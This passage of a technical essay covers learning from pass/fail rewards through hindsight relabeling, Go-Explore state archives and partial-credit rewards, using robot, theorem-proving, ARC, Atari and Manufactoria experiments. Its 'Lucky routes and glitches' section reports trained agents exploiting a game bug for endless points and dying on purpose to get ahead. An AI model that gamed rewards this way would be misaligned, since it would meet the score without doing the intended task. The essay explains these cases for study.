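Lifting required extra help because a box that the robot never grasps stays on the table, so every relabeled goal is on the table too. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore began half the attempts from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found this unnecessary if some of the original targets were on the table and others were in the air. On a physical robot, the trained policy lifted the box to its target in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise added to its observations.

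### A displayed code and a hidden one

Now suppose that the lock displays its six-digit code and changes it after every attempt. The correct entry is always the displayed code, but the learner hasn't yet learned to press the 4 key when the display shows a 4, so it still passes one attempt in a million. When the display reads 350127 and the learner enters 482913, the attempt fails. The entry would have been correct if the display had read 482913, so the program stores it as a correct response to that display.

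Each failure now provides one correct example for every position. If the learner needs only one example to permanently learn a digit in a given position, it takes about 45 attempts on average to see all ten digits in all six positions, after which it can open the lock every time.

Relabeling doesn't help if the code is hidden. The relabeled record is correct, since 482913 would open a lock with that code, but the learner still doesn't know which code to aim for. The new goal comes entirely from the learner's own entry, so it adds no information beyond the fact that the entry failed. Relabeling doesn't help a policy with no goal input either, because counting every entry as a success gives all attempts the same reward, and the policy updates average to zero.

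So relabeling needs a goal that the program can read from an outcome and give to the learner as input. It also needs a checker that works for any such goal. And practice on the goals the learner does reach must help it reach the goal that matters, as it does with the displayed code.

A typical mathematics problem doesn't meet these conditions. If the correct answer is 12 and the model answers 17, the program would need a new problem for which 17 is correct and the model's reasoning is valid. Changing the answer key to 17 without changing the question would train the model to repeat its mistake.

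### Relabeling in arithmetic

Countdown, the puzzle from Verma's token-limit example, is better suited to relabeling because the target number is part of the prompt. Suppose the model has to make 35 from 2, 5 and 9. The answer is (9 − 2) × 5, but the model answers 9 × 5 − 2, which equals 43. A program can evaluate the expression, change the target in the prompt to 43 and store the attempt as a correct solution to that new puzzle.

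The evaluation checks only the final expression. Suppose the model wrote "45 − 2 = 41" in its working. If the program took the new target from that line, training would reinforce a false calculation. Even if the program correctly sets the target to 43, training on the whole attempt makes the false line more likely. The reasoning may also mention the old target of 35, which makes no sense under the new prompt.

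Ordinary passes can also contain mistakes, but they at least reach the target the model was given. Relabeling accepts any working that ends in a legal expression, so it lets in many more attempts with mistakes. The program could check every line of the working, or discard the old attempt and have the model try again with 43 as the target. The ordinary checker can score the new attempts. Relabeling then supplies only a practice puzzle that is known to have a solution.

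### Relabeling in proofs and programs

In formal logic, every step can be checked against the rules of inference. Many automatic provers start with axioms and the negation of the statement to be proved, then derive new statements, called clauses, until they reach a contradiction. A failed search may produce thousands of clauses without reaching a contradiction. In *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021), Aygün, Orseau and colleagues treat each derived clause as a goal that the search did reach.

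Suppose the search derives a clause D. The search then contains most of a proof of D, because adding "not D" to the starting statements would lead to a contradiction in a few more steps. The clauses used to derive D become positive examples for a network that chooses which clause to work on next, and the other clauses become negative examples. D may depend on the negated conjecture as well as the axioms, so it may not follow from the axioms alone. The training example is still valid because it also gives the network the negated conjecture.

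A search that generates n clauses yields about n² positive examples, most of them about long and probably irrelevant clauses. Aygün and colleagues favour examples about short clauses, since the contradiction is a clause of length zero. Their prover began with a basic search method and no example proofs. It eventually matched or beat E, a leading prover with many hand-designed rules, on 16 of 20 groups of problems, and its proofs were shorter about 98% of the time.

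*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the idea to a system that also invents its own conjectures. Many of these, such as 2 + 1 = 0, are false and so cannot be proved. But the search often proves something else along the way. The system trains its prover on that proof and uses the proved statement to train the part that writes conjectures. The paper calls relabeling crucial to the system's steady progress towards harder statements that it could prove.

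When an attempt is a program, running it shows which goal it achieves. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) applied this to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few example inputs and outputs, and the model has to write a program that turns each input into its output. In each round, the model wrote up to 24 programs for each of 400 puzzles. CodeIt then ran the programs on the example inputs and stored each one with the outputs it actually produced, discarding only programs that were invalid or too slow.

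After 100 rounds, the system had solved 59 of the 400 puzzles, while a baseline that randomly altered known solutions had solved 42. Before the first round, the model had trained on 400 other puzzles with solutions and on altered versions of those solutions. The two systems differ in more than relabeling, so the comparison doesn't measure how much relabeling contributed.

A relabeled program is always correct for its new puzzle, but it may not be worth imitating. For example, a long program that accidentally erases the grid is a correct solution to a puzzle whose outputs are all blank. Butt and colleagues reduce this problem by training more often on programs that match more of the real puzzle's example outputs.

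### When a model judges the new goal

When a robot follows spoken or written instructions, counting its failed attempt as a success at another goal requires a new instruction in words, and no fixed rule can produce one from a video. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to write the new instruction. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, the model may write "put the tape in the bowl".

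The model takes one failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes a new instruction, or "Nothing" if the robot did nothing meaningful. In a separate query, it scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases. All the attempts need the same instruction because GRPO compares their rewards. The program then adds the relabeled group's update to the ordinary one.

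In a simulated test, the robot had to close a microwave door and never succeeded at first. Its success rate stayed at zero with standard GRPO, but with relabeling it reached 60% after 60 training steps and eventually 94%. The relabeled instructions included putting a mug in the microwave and pulling the door open. Xu and colleagues suggest that practice with the same door and the idea of opening it helped the robot learn to close it.

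On a physical robot, relabeling raised the success rate on the container task from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. Since GRPO improved too, the robot's true pass rate at the start can't have been exactly zero.

Xu and colleagues also tested incorrect labels by swapping the new instructions between groups in the microwave experiment. The movements and advantages stayed the same, but final success fell from 94% to zero. In another test, random rewards produced little improvement. Nonzero advantages in an all-fail group are therefore not enough on their own.

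The largest set of experiments provides less evidence about how a learner gets its first pass, because the robot could sometimes do each of the 40 simulated tasks from the start. Training with relabeling took about 6 steps to reach the level that GRPO reached in about 30. Relabeling every group with an average reward below 0.8 worked better than relabeling only groups in which almost every attempt failed, so part of the gain came from groups that already contained passes.

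A vision-language model can also mistake an accidental movement for a completed task. Both queries depend on the same model's judgement, though a smaller version of the model preserved most of the benefit. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses no pass/fail check on the new instruction. A model describes the route a simulated agent took, and a score for how well the words match the images determines how strongly the agent imitates that route. An expert also corrects the agent at every step, so its training doesn't depend on a rare first pass.

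Relabeling can help even without changing the learner's weights. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents that operate computers, use software tools and edit spreadsheets. A language model reads a failed attempt and writes a task that the agent's behaviour would have completed. The agent then tries the new task, and about half of the failed attempts turn into passes.

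The system turns lessons from its attempts into written recipes, which the agent looks up later. A person could find and delete a mistaken recipe more easily than they could find and undo a change in the weights. But the original task's grading script can't check the rewritten task, so a lesson is only as reliable as the judgement that the attempt succeeded at the new task. The full system, of which relabeling was only one part, improved results on three benchmarks by 4.2 to 8.4 percentage points.

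### What relabeled training optimizes

Let μ(g) be the share of relabeled records with goal g, and p(g) the learner's chance of reaching g when it tries. Training on those records favours policies with a high value of

Σ μ(g) p(g),

which is average success over the goals that the learner happens to reach. The original goal contributes nothing to this sum until some attempt reaches it. As the learner improves, it reaches harder goals, so μ changes during training and can act as an automatic curriculum. It can also get stuck. If the learner with the displayed code enters 000000 whatever it sees, every relabeled record shows a display of 000000. The learner then has perfect success on its relabeled goals and fails on almost every real one.

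Some randomness in the attempts helps prevent this. Xu and colleagues varied the noise in the robot's movements and found that an intermediate amount worked best. With too little noise, the robot explored too few behaviours, and with too much, its movements became incoherent.

Keeping the original goals in the replay buffer also means part of the training is still on the real task. In the simplest version of Hindsight Experience Replay, half the records have the original goal. With four substitute goals per step, a fifth do, and results worsened with more than eight substitutes. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested relabeling when only one goal mattered. It still helped a great deal, but the learner improved faster when its attempts aimed at many goals. A policy trained on many goals can also return to states it has reached before, which is useful for the archives in the next section.

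Simply imitating relabeled attempts is more limited than Q-learning. If no stored attempt went from a given state to a given goal, imitation provides no action to learn for that pair (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *GCHR*, adds a term that pulls the policy towards the actions it would take for other goals visited in the same attempt. This assumes that different states satisfying one goal are about equally good starting points for reaching another. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, a method that imitated relabeled attempts reached 1.5% success after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method.

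### When luck looks like skill

In the bit-flipping task, the same action always has the same effect, so a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. In a random environment, an attempt may reach a goal by luck. Relabeling stores that attempt as a success at the goal it reached, and if the same actions lead somewhere else on other attempts, it stores those as successes at other goals.

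Suppose a learner can try to reach a ledge by jumping or climbing, and lands in a pit if it misses. Jumping reaches the ledge 10% of the time and climbing 30%. The learner makes 100 attempts of each kind. It aims for the ledge on every climb but on only ten of the jumps, because it usually jumps when its goal is the pit. The program stores each attempt with its original goal and again with the outcome as the goal. These are the average results for the records that have the ledge as their goal:

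| Records with the ledge as goal | Jump | Climb |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 pass, 9 failures | 30 passes, 70 failures |
| Relabeled | 10 passes | 30 passes |
| Estimated success | 11 of 20, or 55% | 60 of 130, or 46% |
| True success | 10% | 30% |

The learner now prefers jumping, although climbing works three times as often. Both estimates are too high because a relabeled record always counts as a pass. The error is larger for jumping because it has few original failures to offset the lucky passes.

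One correction is to choose the new goal without regard to how the attempt ended. If the program copies all 200 attempts with the ledge as the goal, including those that ended in the pit, the estimates become 11 of 110 for jumping and 60 of 200 for climbing, which are exactly right. But successes become rare again when there are many possible goals. On the lock with a displayed code, a substitute code chosen without looking at the entry would match it one time in a million.

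Xu and colleagues' shared instruction partly corrects the inflated pass rate. The new goal comes from one attempt, which will nearly always pass, but the model also judges the rest of the group against that goal. If a group of eight jumps is relabeled after one that reached the ledge, and the other seven would pass 10% of the time, the average pass rate is 21%. That is about twice the true rate of 10%, but much closer to it than the 100% that would result from keeping only the jump that reached the ledge.

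Lei and colleagues cite four earlier attempts to correct the bias with additional learning or planning. One learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to generate the substitute goals. These goals needn't depend on what happened to follow one particular action, but errors in the learned model can create a new bias. Lei and colleagues add that such corrections usually need extra networks or planning, which take more computation and can make training unstable.

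A separate correction accounts for the learner having chosen its actions while aiming at a different goal. For a policy gradient method, the exact version is the importance weighting that Agrawal and colleagues use for hints, with the new and old goals in place of the bare and hinted prompts. The weight multiplies together one ratio for each step so far, so it can become extremely small over a long attempt. In Xu and colleagues' robot data, its median was about two trillionths, and training with it gave worse results than GRPO. They therefore use only the ratio for the current step, which had a median of 0.94. This introduces some bias because it ignores how the new goal would have affected the earlier steps, but it makes the updates much less noisy.

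## Can the learner store partial attempts and return to them?

A failed attempt may get most of the way to a solution before it goes wrong. The learner can store the states its attempts reach in an archive and start later attempts from them. This works like a guided start, except that the learner finds the starting points itself and nobody has to know a solution.

Archives grew out of work on novelty bonuses, which reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar states. A count-based bonus might add 1/√n to the reward the nth time the learner enters a state. A curiosity bonus is larger for states that a network predicts badly, which tend to be states the learner has rarely seen. With either kind, attempts that all fail the checker can still receive different rewards, so the policy can learn from them.

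On the original lock, a bonus for entering new codes only discourages repeats, which at best halves the length of the search. Bonuses are more useful when some states lie on the way to others, as in a maze or a long video game.

### Two ways to lose a promising state

By 2018, learners with novelty bonuses were averaging about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than twice the average human score. On another Atari game, Pitfall, no learner had scored above zero unless it had human demonstrations or played a version with no randomness. Pitfall has only 32 rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so learners usually ended up standing still. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests that novelty bonuses fail for two reasons, which it calls detachment and derailment.

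Detachment means losing track of a promising region. Suppose a learner starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one, then wanders into the eastern maze by chance and explores all of it. The learner has already used up most of the bonus along the route to the unexplored half of the western maze, so it has little incentive to return. The network may also have forgotten the route while training on the eastern maze.

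Derailment means failing to get back to a promising state because of random actions along the way. Most learners explore by adding randomness to everything they do. If 5% of a learner's actions are wrong, it completes a sequence of 100 exact actions about once in 170 attempts. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises its success rate to 37%, but the learner then tries little that is new once it reaches the promising state.

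Ideally, a policy would act predictably in familiar states and randomly in unfamiliar ones. But neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, and an entropy bonus adds randomness in familiar states too.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore deals with both problems by storing promising states and returning to them before it explores. It groups similar states into cells, and the archive keeps one state for each cell, along with the actions that led there. The archive starts with only the initial state, and the first phase repeats four steps:

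1. **Select** a cell at random, favouring cells that seem more promising.
2. **Return** to its stored state, without any exploration on the way.
3. **Explore** from there. In the Atari experiments, this means 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the previous one so that the character tends to keep moving in the same direction.
4. **Update** the archive with any new cells. If exploration reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new state and route replace the old ones.

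In the simplest version of the weights, from Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, a cell that n explorations have visited gets the weight

W = 1/√(n + 1),

and its chance of selection is W divided by the sum of all the weights. A cell with three visits has a weight of 0.5, and one with 99 visits has a weight of 0.1. No weight ever reaches zero, so the search can always go back to an old cell.

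A game emulator can save its exact state and restore it later, so returning to a partial attempt takes almost no computation. In one set of 2019 runs, Go-Explore finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge after 58 million frames on average. Replaying the actions from the start each time would have taken about 1.5 billion frames.

The first phase produces fixed sequences of actions without training a neural network. These sequences work only if the game responds the same way every time, so a second phase trains a policy with randomness added to the game. It uses the backward curriculum that Salimans and Chen applied to a human recording, but with Go-Explore's own trajectories. In the 2019 experiments, training on one trajectory succeeded only 40% of the time, while all five runs that trained on ten trajectories succeeded.

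### A lock that clicks

Suppose the lock clicks after each correct digit and resets after each wrong one. The learner can now tell how many digits are right so far, and each number of clicks can be a cell.

If the learner always returns to the deepest cell and presses one random key, it finds the next digit after ten tries on average, so six digits take about 60 tries. A backward curriculum takes the same number, but it needs a trainer who knows the code, while here the learner gets its information from the clicks.

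Choosing among the cells at random is slower. Before the first click there is one cell to choose from, before the second click there are two, and so on up to six. With k cells, the learner picks the deepest one once in k tries, so the next digit takes 10k tries on average. The total is

10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 210.

Weights that favour rarely visited cells should give a total somewhere between 60 and 210.

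These figures include only the new key presses, as if the learner could restore a half-opened lock. On a real lock, it would have to re-enter the digits it already knew before each try. Always exploring from the deepest cell would still take 60 tries, but about 210 key presses in total.

Without the clicks and resets, the archive has nothing useful to store. It could keep every sequence of digits the learner has entered, but 48 would look no more promising than 73, and returning to either would not shorten the search.

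### What counts as a new cell

The clicks help only if the program uses them to assign states to cells. Suppose it ignores the sound and puts every unopened state of the lock in one cell. A state with one correct digit then shares a cell with the initial state but took longer to reach, so the program discards it. Every exploration therefore starts from the initial state and has to get six digits right in a row.

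Cells can also be too narrow. If a cell's definition includes the time on a nearby clock, every key press produces a new cell, and the archive fills with thousands of copies of the same few situations.

Go-Explore ran into both problems on Pitfall in 2019. Its basic cells were shrunken greyscale images of the screen, 11 pixels by 8, with eight levels of brightness. These had worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, but on Pitfall the search reached about 22 rooms, scored no points, and soon stopped finding new cells. With 16 levels of brightness, it reached up to 30 rooms, then ran out of memory.

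The 2021 version adjusts the image size and brightness levels as it runs. It takes a sample of recent screens and looks for settings that spread them evenly over roughly a target number of cells. If n is the number of cells a setting produces and T is the target, the program maximizes

(evenness of the spread) / √(|n/T − 1| + 1).

Evenness is the entropy of the distribution of screens over cells, divided by its maximum. The formula penalizes both settings that group nearly all screens together and settings that give every screen its own cell.

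A researcher who knows the game can define cells directly. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues used the character's position, the room, the level and the keys the character was carrying. They gave extra weight to cells with unexplored neighbours and divided a cell's weight by ten for each level it was behind the furthest one reached. With this knowledge, every run finished the first level, after 58 million frames on average. Only 57 of 100 runs finished it when cells were defined from the image, and those runs took 640 million frames.

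### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

The table gives the average scores of the final policies, all tested with randomness in the game. "Known features" means researchers chose what the cells record.

| Version | Cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, restores states | Images | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019, restores states | Known features | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021, restores states | Images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
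| 2021, restores states | Known features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, learns to return | Known features | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |

Most of the improvement with image cells between 2019 and 2021 came on Pitfall. The self-adjusting images are a likely reason, though other details of the algorithm also changed.

Scores on Montezuma's Revenge with known features are so high partly because the levels after the third are nearly identical to it. The 2019 policies were trained on trajectories that ended with level three, yet they finished about 50 levels on average. The player in the earlier human recording earned more points than any of these trajectories but never finished level three, which probably explains why the policy trained on that recording scored so much lower.

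The comparison with earlier algorithms somewhat favors Go-Explore. Most of them had to train on a game with randomness throughout, while Go-Explore could explore a predictable version first and deal with randomness later. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this is fair when the aim is a reliable final policy, since robots also tend to train in simulators first. That seems reasonable, but the scores don't show how well Go-Explore would work without a simulator.

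### A robot with a pass/fail reward

Atari games give points along the way, so they aren't pure pass/fail tasks. A 2021 robot experiment comes much closer. A simulated arm had to put an object on a specified shelf out of four, two of which had latched doors. It earned a reward only when the object was on the right shelf.

Ordinary reinforcement learning found no reward in a billion frames, and adding a count-based novelty bonus didn't help, even over two billion frames. Go-Explore found successful trajectories for all four shelves in every run, using 20 million frames each. Its second phase then produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs.

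The cells recorded the position of the gripper, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and the positions of any door and latch. The researchers therefore built in a good deal of knowledge about the task. But the learner with the novelty bonus used the same cells, so this knowledge can't explain the difference between the two methods.

Ecoffet and colleagues blame derailment. In all 20 runs they examined with the bonus, the arm grasped the object at some point. But in 18 of them, it grasped the object less than about a tenth as often as it touched it, even though grasping was rarer and so earned a larger bonus. This shows that the learner had trouble repeating a grasp, but not that random actions were the cause, because grasping is hard to learn anyway. Go-Explore could restore a state in which the gripper already held the object, and the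 learner with the bonus could not, so some of Go-Explore's advantage must come from restoring states.

### Learning the way back

A physical robot can't jump back to a saved state. For such cases, the 2021 paper trains a policy to return to cells in the archive. Like the policies in hindsight relabeling, it takes a goal as input.

Policies often fail to reach distant goals, so the program gives the learner a series of nearby ones. The program takes the best route found so far to the selected cell and sets the cells along it as goals, one at a time. The learner earns a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches before the last, and 3 for the last. It can skip up to nine cells ahead without losing the reward. It also trains by imitating stored trajectories, because successes at difficult obstacles are rare at first.

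To limit derailment, the program adds randomness only when the learner seems stuck. It divides the policy's scores for the different actions, before the softmax, by

1 + (0.01 × extra steps)²,

where the extra steps are those beyond the number the stored route took to reach the next goal. On schedule, the divisor is 1 and nothing changes. After 100 extra steps it is 2, which makes the policy's choices noticeably more random.

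After returning, the learner explores either by taking random actions or by using the policy to aim for new goals, such as a neighbouring cell that isn't in the archive yet. It chooses between the two with equal probability. Both methods were about equally good at the start of training. By the end, the learner had found roughly four times as many new cells by aiming for goals as by taking random actions, because a learner that knows how to climb a ladder can use that skill in any room.

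This version scored far lower than the one that restores states, but it still beat the average human on both games with known features. It also needs no second phase, because its policy has already trained in a game with randomness.

### Letting a language model choose

Go-Explore needs someone to define the cells and the selection weights, which is difficult when the states are text descriptions. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses GPT-4 to make these choices. GPT-4 picks the most promising state from the list of stored states, chooses which actions to try, and decides whether each new state is interesting enough to keep.

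"Tree of Thoughts" tested this kind of search on the Game of 24, a pass/fail puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, 10 − 4 leaves 6, 9 and 13. Then 13 − 9 leaves 6 and 4, which multiply to 24. The search can store each set of remaining numbers and return to it later.

Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test puzzles within 150 operations. It reached a 100% success rate 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows each line of play to its end before trying another. GPT-4 agents without an archive levelled off and eventually fell behind even depth-first search. However, each puzzle has at most 1,152 possible sequences of operations, so exhaustive search always succeeds fairly quickly. The result shows that GPT-4 can shorten a search, but not that it can find a success as rare as one in a million.

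The program also lists the actions it has already tried from each stored state. On the clicking lock, a learner that never repeated a failed digit would need 5.5 tries per digit instead of 10, for a total of 33. GPT-4's judgement could add little more there, because no digit is more plausible than another. In the Game of 24, however, GPT-4 may recognize that 6 and 4 are a good pair to have left.

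Lu and colleagues search for solutions but don't train the model on them. Solving one puzzle therefore doesn't make GPT-4 better at the next, unless someone puts the solution in its prompt or adds a training phase like Go-Explore's.

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) describes GLoW, a system that plays text adventure games such as Zork. Its language model learns from whole trajectories as well as single states. GLoW keeps the five highest-scoring trajectories and asks the model where they got stuck and what might lie beyond. The model uses this analysis to choose a stored state, and the program replays the actions that lead there.

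From that state, GLoW makes three attempts in a row. After each one, the model compares the attempts so far and identifies which decisions seemed to help. In one example from Zork, the player reaches a cellar but can't get past a troll. The model infers that taking a sword earlier would help, although the game gives no immediate points for it.

GLoW performed about as well as the best reinforcement learning methods on these games with 100 to 800 times fewer interactions. It also scored highest among language-model agents, each of which had 1,000 steps per game. Zork is old and famous, so the model may have been trained on walkthroughs of it. That could explain part of the advantage over methods that learn from scratch, but probably less of the advantage over other language-model agents.

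GLoW ranks trajectories by the points they earn, so its feedback is more detailed than pass/fail. If every trajectory scored zero until the game was won, they would all tie. The model could still guess which ones were promising, but it couldn't use the scores to correct a bad guess.

### Archives of programs

Go-Explore builds on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution found in each of many categories. AlphaEvolve, a program-search system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also draws on MAP-Elites. A language model proposes changes to stored programs, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. AlphaEvolve needs a graded score, such as a program's speed or the size of a mathematical construction, to select which programs to develop further.

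The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It chooses which agents to modify partly by the share of programming tasks they solve. Each task is pass/fail, but the share is graded, so an agent that solves 21 out of 100 tasks scores higher than one that solves 20. If there were only one task and every agent failed it, the scores would tie, as they do for the population of codes on the original lock.

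A program archive could group failed programs by what they do, for instance by their outputs on test inputs. This would keep a variety of programs without needing a graded score, but it wouldn't show which were closest to passing. Programs are also harder to extend than saved game states. A player who returns to a room in a game can carry on from there, while changing one line of a program may break everything that worked before.

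### Lucky routes and glitches

Go-Explore's first phase mainly rewards the number of different cells the search reaches. Within each cell, it prefers a higher score and then a shorter route. With a pass/fail checker, all unfinished attempts have the same score, so it prefers the shortest route to each cell.

An archive that prefers short routes can end up keeping one that worked only by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway. It can take a safe but distant bridge or run across the road, which is shorter but nearly always fatal. Suppose the road has ten lanes, and each is clear half the time whatever the robot does. If the robot can save its progress after each lane, it gets across in about 20 tries at single lanes. Without saving, it survives only one crossing in 1,024. The archive still stores the lucky crossing and discards the longer route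 over the bridge.

The robot may get through the third lane by luck on one crossing and fail there on the next. The lock doesn't have this problem because a correct digit stays correct.

The second phase guards against such routes by training under noise. Like any backward curriculum, it maximizes the score from each starting point, so the policy doesn't have to copy the original actions. It can drop wasted moves and replace a risky step with a safer one nearby. The 2021 version does, however, also include a small imitation term.

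The final policies scored higher than the trajectories from the first phase on seven of the 11 Atari games in the 2021 experiments, and equaled them on one. On Gravitar, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588, perhaps because some of the best trajectories depended on exact timing or because the policy was hard to train.

But noise can't make a lucky highway crossing reliable. If the second phase receives only such crossings, it fails, and the archive no longer contains the bridge route. Giving it many different trajectories would help if some of them used the bridge. The version that learns to return is better protected because it has to cross again every time it explores the far side. It can also record how often it succeeds and keep a reliable route instead of replacing it with a shorter, riskier one. Ecoffet and colleagues propose this safeguard but didn't need it in their experiments.

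Noise doesn't necessarily remove glitches either. In Montezuma's Revenge, a sequence of actions lets the player stay in a treasure room indefinitely and keep collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. In 2019, 57 runs with image cells finished the first level, and the best trajectory in 51 of them used this bug. The researchers discarded those trajectories before the second phase, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise would have removed the trick. If a policy could trigger the bug reliably, training for points would reinforce it.

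Under noise, the version that learns to return picked up the dubious trick of dying on purpose to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. Montezuma's Revenge has no direct penalty for losing a life, and the trick worked reliably despite the randomness in the game. But it left the player without a spare life, which the emulator required for moving to the next level because of a bug. The researchers solved both problems by ending each attempt at the first death.

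## Does credit for partly correct answers lead to fully correct ones?

Suppose the lock now shows, after each attempt, how many of the six digits are correct. The learner enters any code, then tries the other nine digits in the first position. If one of them raises the count, that digit is correct, and if none does, the original digit was. The learner repeats this for the other five positions and opens the lock within 54 further attempts.

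Partial credit also makes gradient training much easier here. If each correct digit adds one sixth of a point to the reward, the initial gradient for each correct digit is about 17,000 times as large as with a pass/fail reward.

Both approaches work because each digit is right or wrong regardless of the others. A digit that earns credit in a mostly wrong code is also part of the code that opens the lock, so the learner never has to undo something that earned credit.

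### When the conditions interact

Suppose ten tests score each code. The code 222222 passes nine of them, 739185 passes all ten, and every other code passes none. A learner that finds 222222 loses all its credit if it changes any one digit. To reach the correct code, it has to change all six digits at once. Its score of 90% doesn't show that every digit is wrong.

Real programs can get stuck in a similar way. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem in which the program must find, for each entry in a grid of numbers, the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt divided very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Fixing it would take a different algorithm. Another attempt had a more useful approach but passed fewer tests because it contained a logical error.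 Rewarding the share of tests passed therefore pushed the model towards the first attempt and away from the second, which needed only a small repair.

### A family of puzzles with no passes

Partial credit did get a learner started in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks designed to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it can't already do. The main experiment used Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. The factory can remove the first symbol and route the robot by that symbol's colour, or add a symbol to the end. Sun and colleagues wrote new puzzles and invented a text syntax for the factories, so the model couldn't have memorized the solutions.

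In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given string, such as BRRR (blue, red, red, red). The untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. In one failed attempt, its design rejected a tape as soon as a symbol broke the pattern. It would accept BRRR but reject BBRRR, because the second B came where the design required an R. A correct factory treats that second B as a possible new start of the string.

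The failed design still gives the right verdict on every tape that either lacks BRRR or starts with it. It could therefore pass many tests without using the main idea, which is to keep looking after a mismatch.

Sun and colleagues trained on 742 HAS puzzles, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each. They compared three reward schemes:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict: 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | Training stalled |
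| Per-test: the share of tests passed | Reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of attempts passing every test |
| Per-test first, then strict | Full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100% |

The final model solved essentially all of the 100 held-out puzzles.

Some attempts probably passed in full during the 450 flat steps. Those steps included about 346,000 attempts, so even a pass rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 full passes, and a rate of 1% would have produced about 3,500. The curve looks flat because these rates are hard to tell from zero on a scale that runs to 100%.

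A sudden rise in the pass rate also doesn't require a sudden insight. If a softmax policy chooses between one right and one wrong answer and follows the exact gradient of the pass rate, it spends about 89% of the time it takes to go from a pass rate of 0.1% to 50% below 1%. Each success makes the next more likely, so progress accelerates. Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, but steady growth from a very small probability could produce much the same curve.

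The experiment is good evidence that the per-test stage helped, because the run that included it later improved sharply and the strict run did not. It doesn't directly show how the stage helped. No puzzle passed in 128 attempts before training, and fewer than one attempt in 10,000 passed at the end of the per-test stage, so those figures alone don't show that full passes became more common. The listed settings use the same random seed throughout, so the 450-step wait could have been much shorter or longer with a different seed.

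### Why per-test reward levels off

A policy with three possible answers shows how partial credit can stop helping. A failure earns 0, a near miss earns 0.9, and a full solution earns 1. Each answer has a logit, the adjustable number that the softmax turns into a probability. The gradient of the average reward with respect to an answer's logit is

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − average reward).

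The average reward at the start is 0.0091, which gives these values:

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Gradient for its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0.9899 | −0.0090 |
| Near miss | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0089 |
| Full solution | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |

The near miss's logit grows about 90 times as fast as the full solution's, even though the full solution receives slightly more reward, because the policy produces the near miss 100 times as often.

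If training follows this gradient exactly, the full solution still becomes more likely at first, because failures are losing probability. Its probability reaches about 0.0005 when failures and near misses are equally common, then falls as near misses take over, and is back to about 0.0001 by the time they make up 99% of attempts. The average reward is then 0.891, so the full solution's logit grows at only about a ninth of its original rate. Training hasn't changed which answer is best, which the next section discusses, but progress towards that answer has almost stopped.

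Making the reward stricter can help only a little. *RefineRL* (2026) takes the share of tests a program passes before its first failure and squares it, so that later tests matter more. Squaring cuts the near miss's reward from 0.9 to 0.81, but its logit still grows about 81 times as fast as the full solution's. For the two logits to grow equally fast at the start, the near miss's reward would have to be only about 0.01.

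Switching to the strict reward removes the near misses' advantage. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains one full solution, 14 near misses and one failure. With the 0.9 reward for near misses, GRPO gives the full solution an advantage of about 0.7 and each near miss about 0.2. With the strict reward, the full solution gets about 3.9 and the other 15 attempts each get a small negative advantage.

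However, the switch can't fully explain DELTA's success. In the three-answer policy, a full solution is no more likely after the per-test reward levels off than it was at the start, so the first stage would have gained nothing. A language model can do better because different answers share parts. Training on near misses may teach it to write valid factory code or track how much of the string it has seen, and a full solution needs these skills too. Partial credit is likely to help a learner reach its first passing answer when the near misses teach something that a full solution also uses.

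### Faster starts and failed ones

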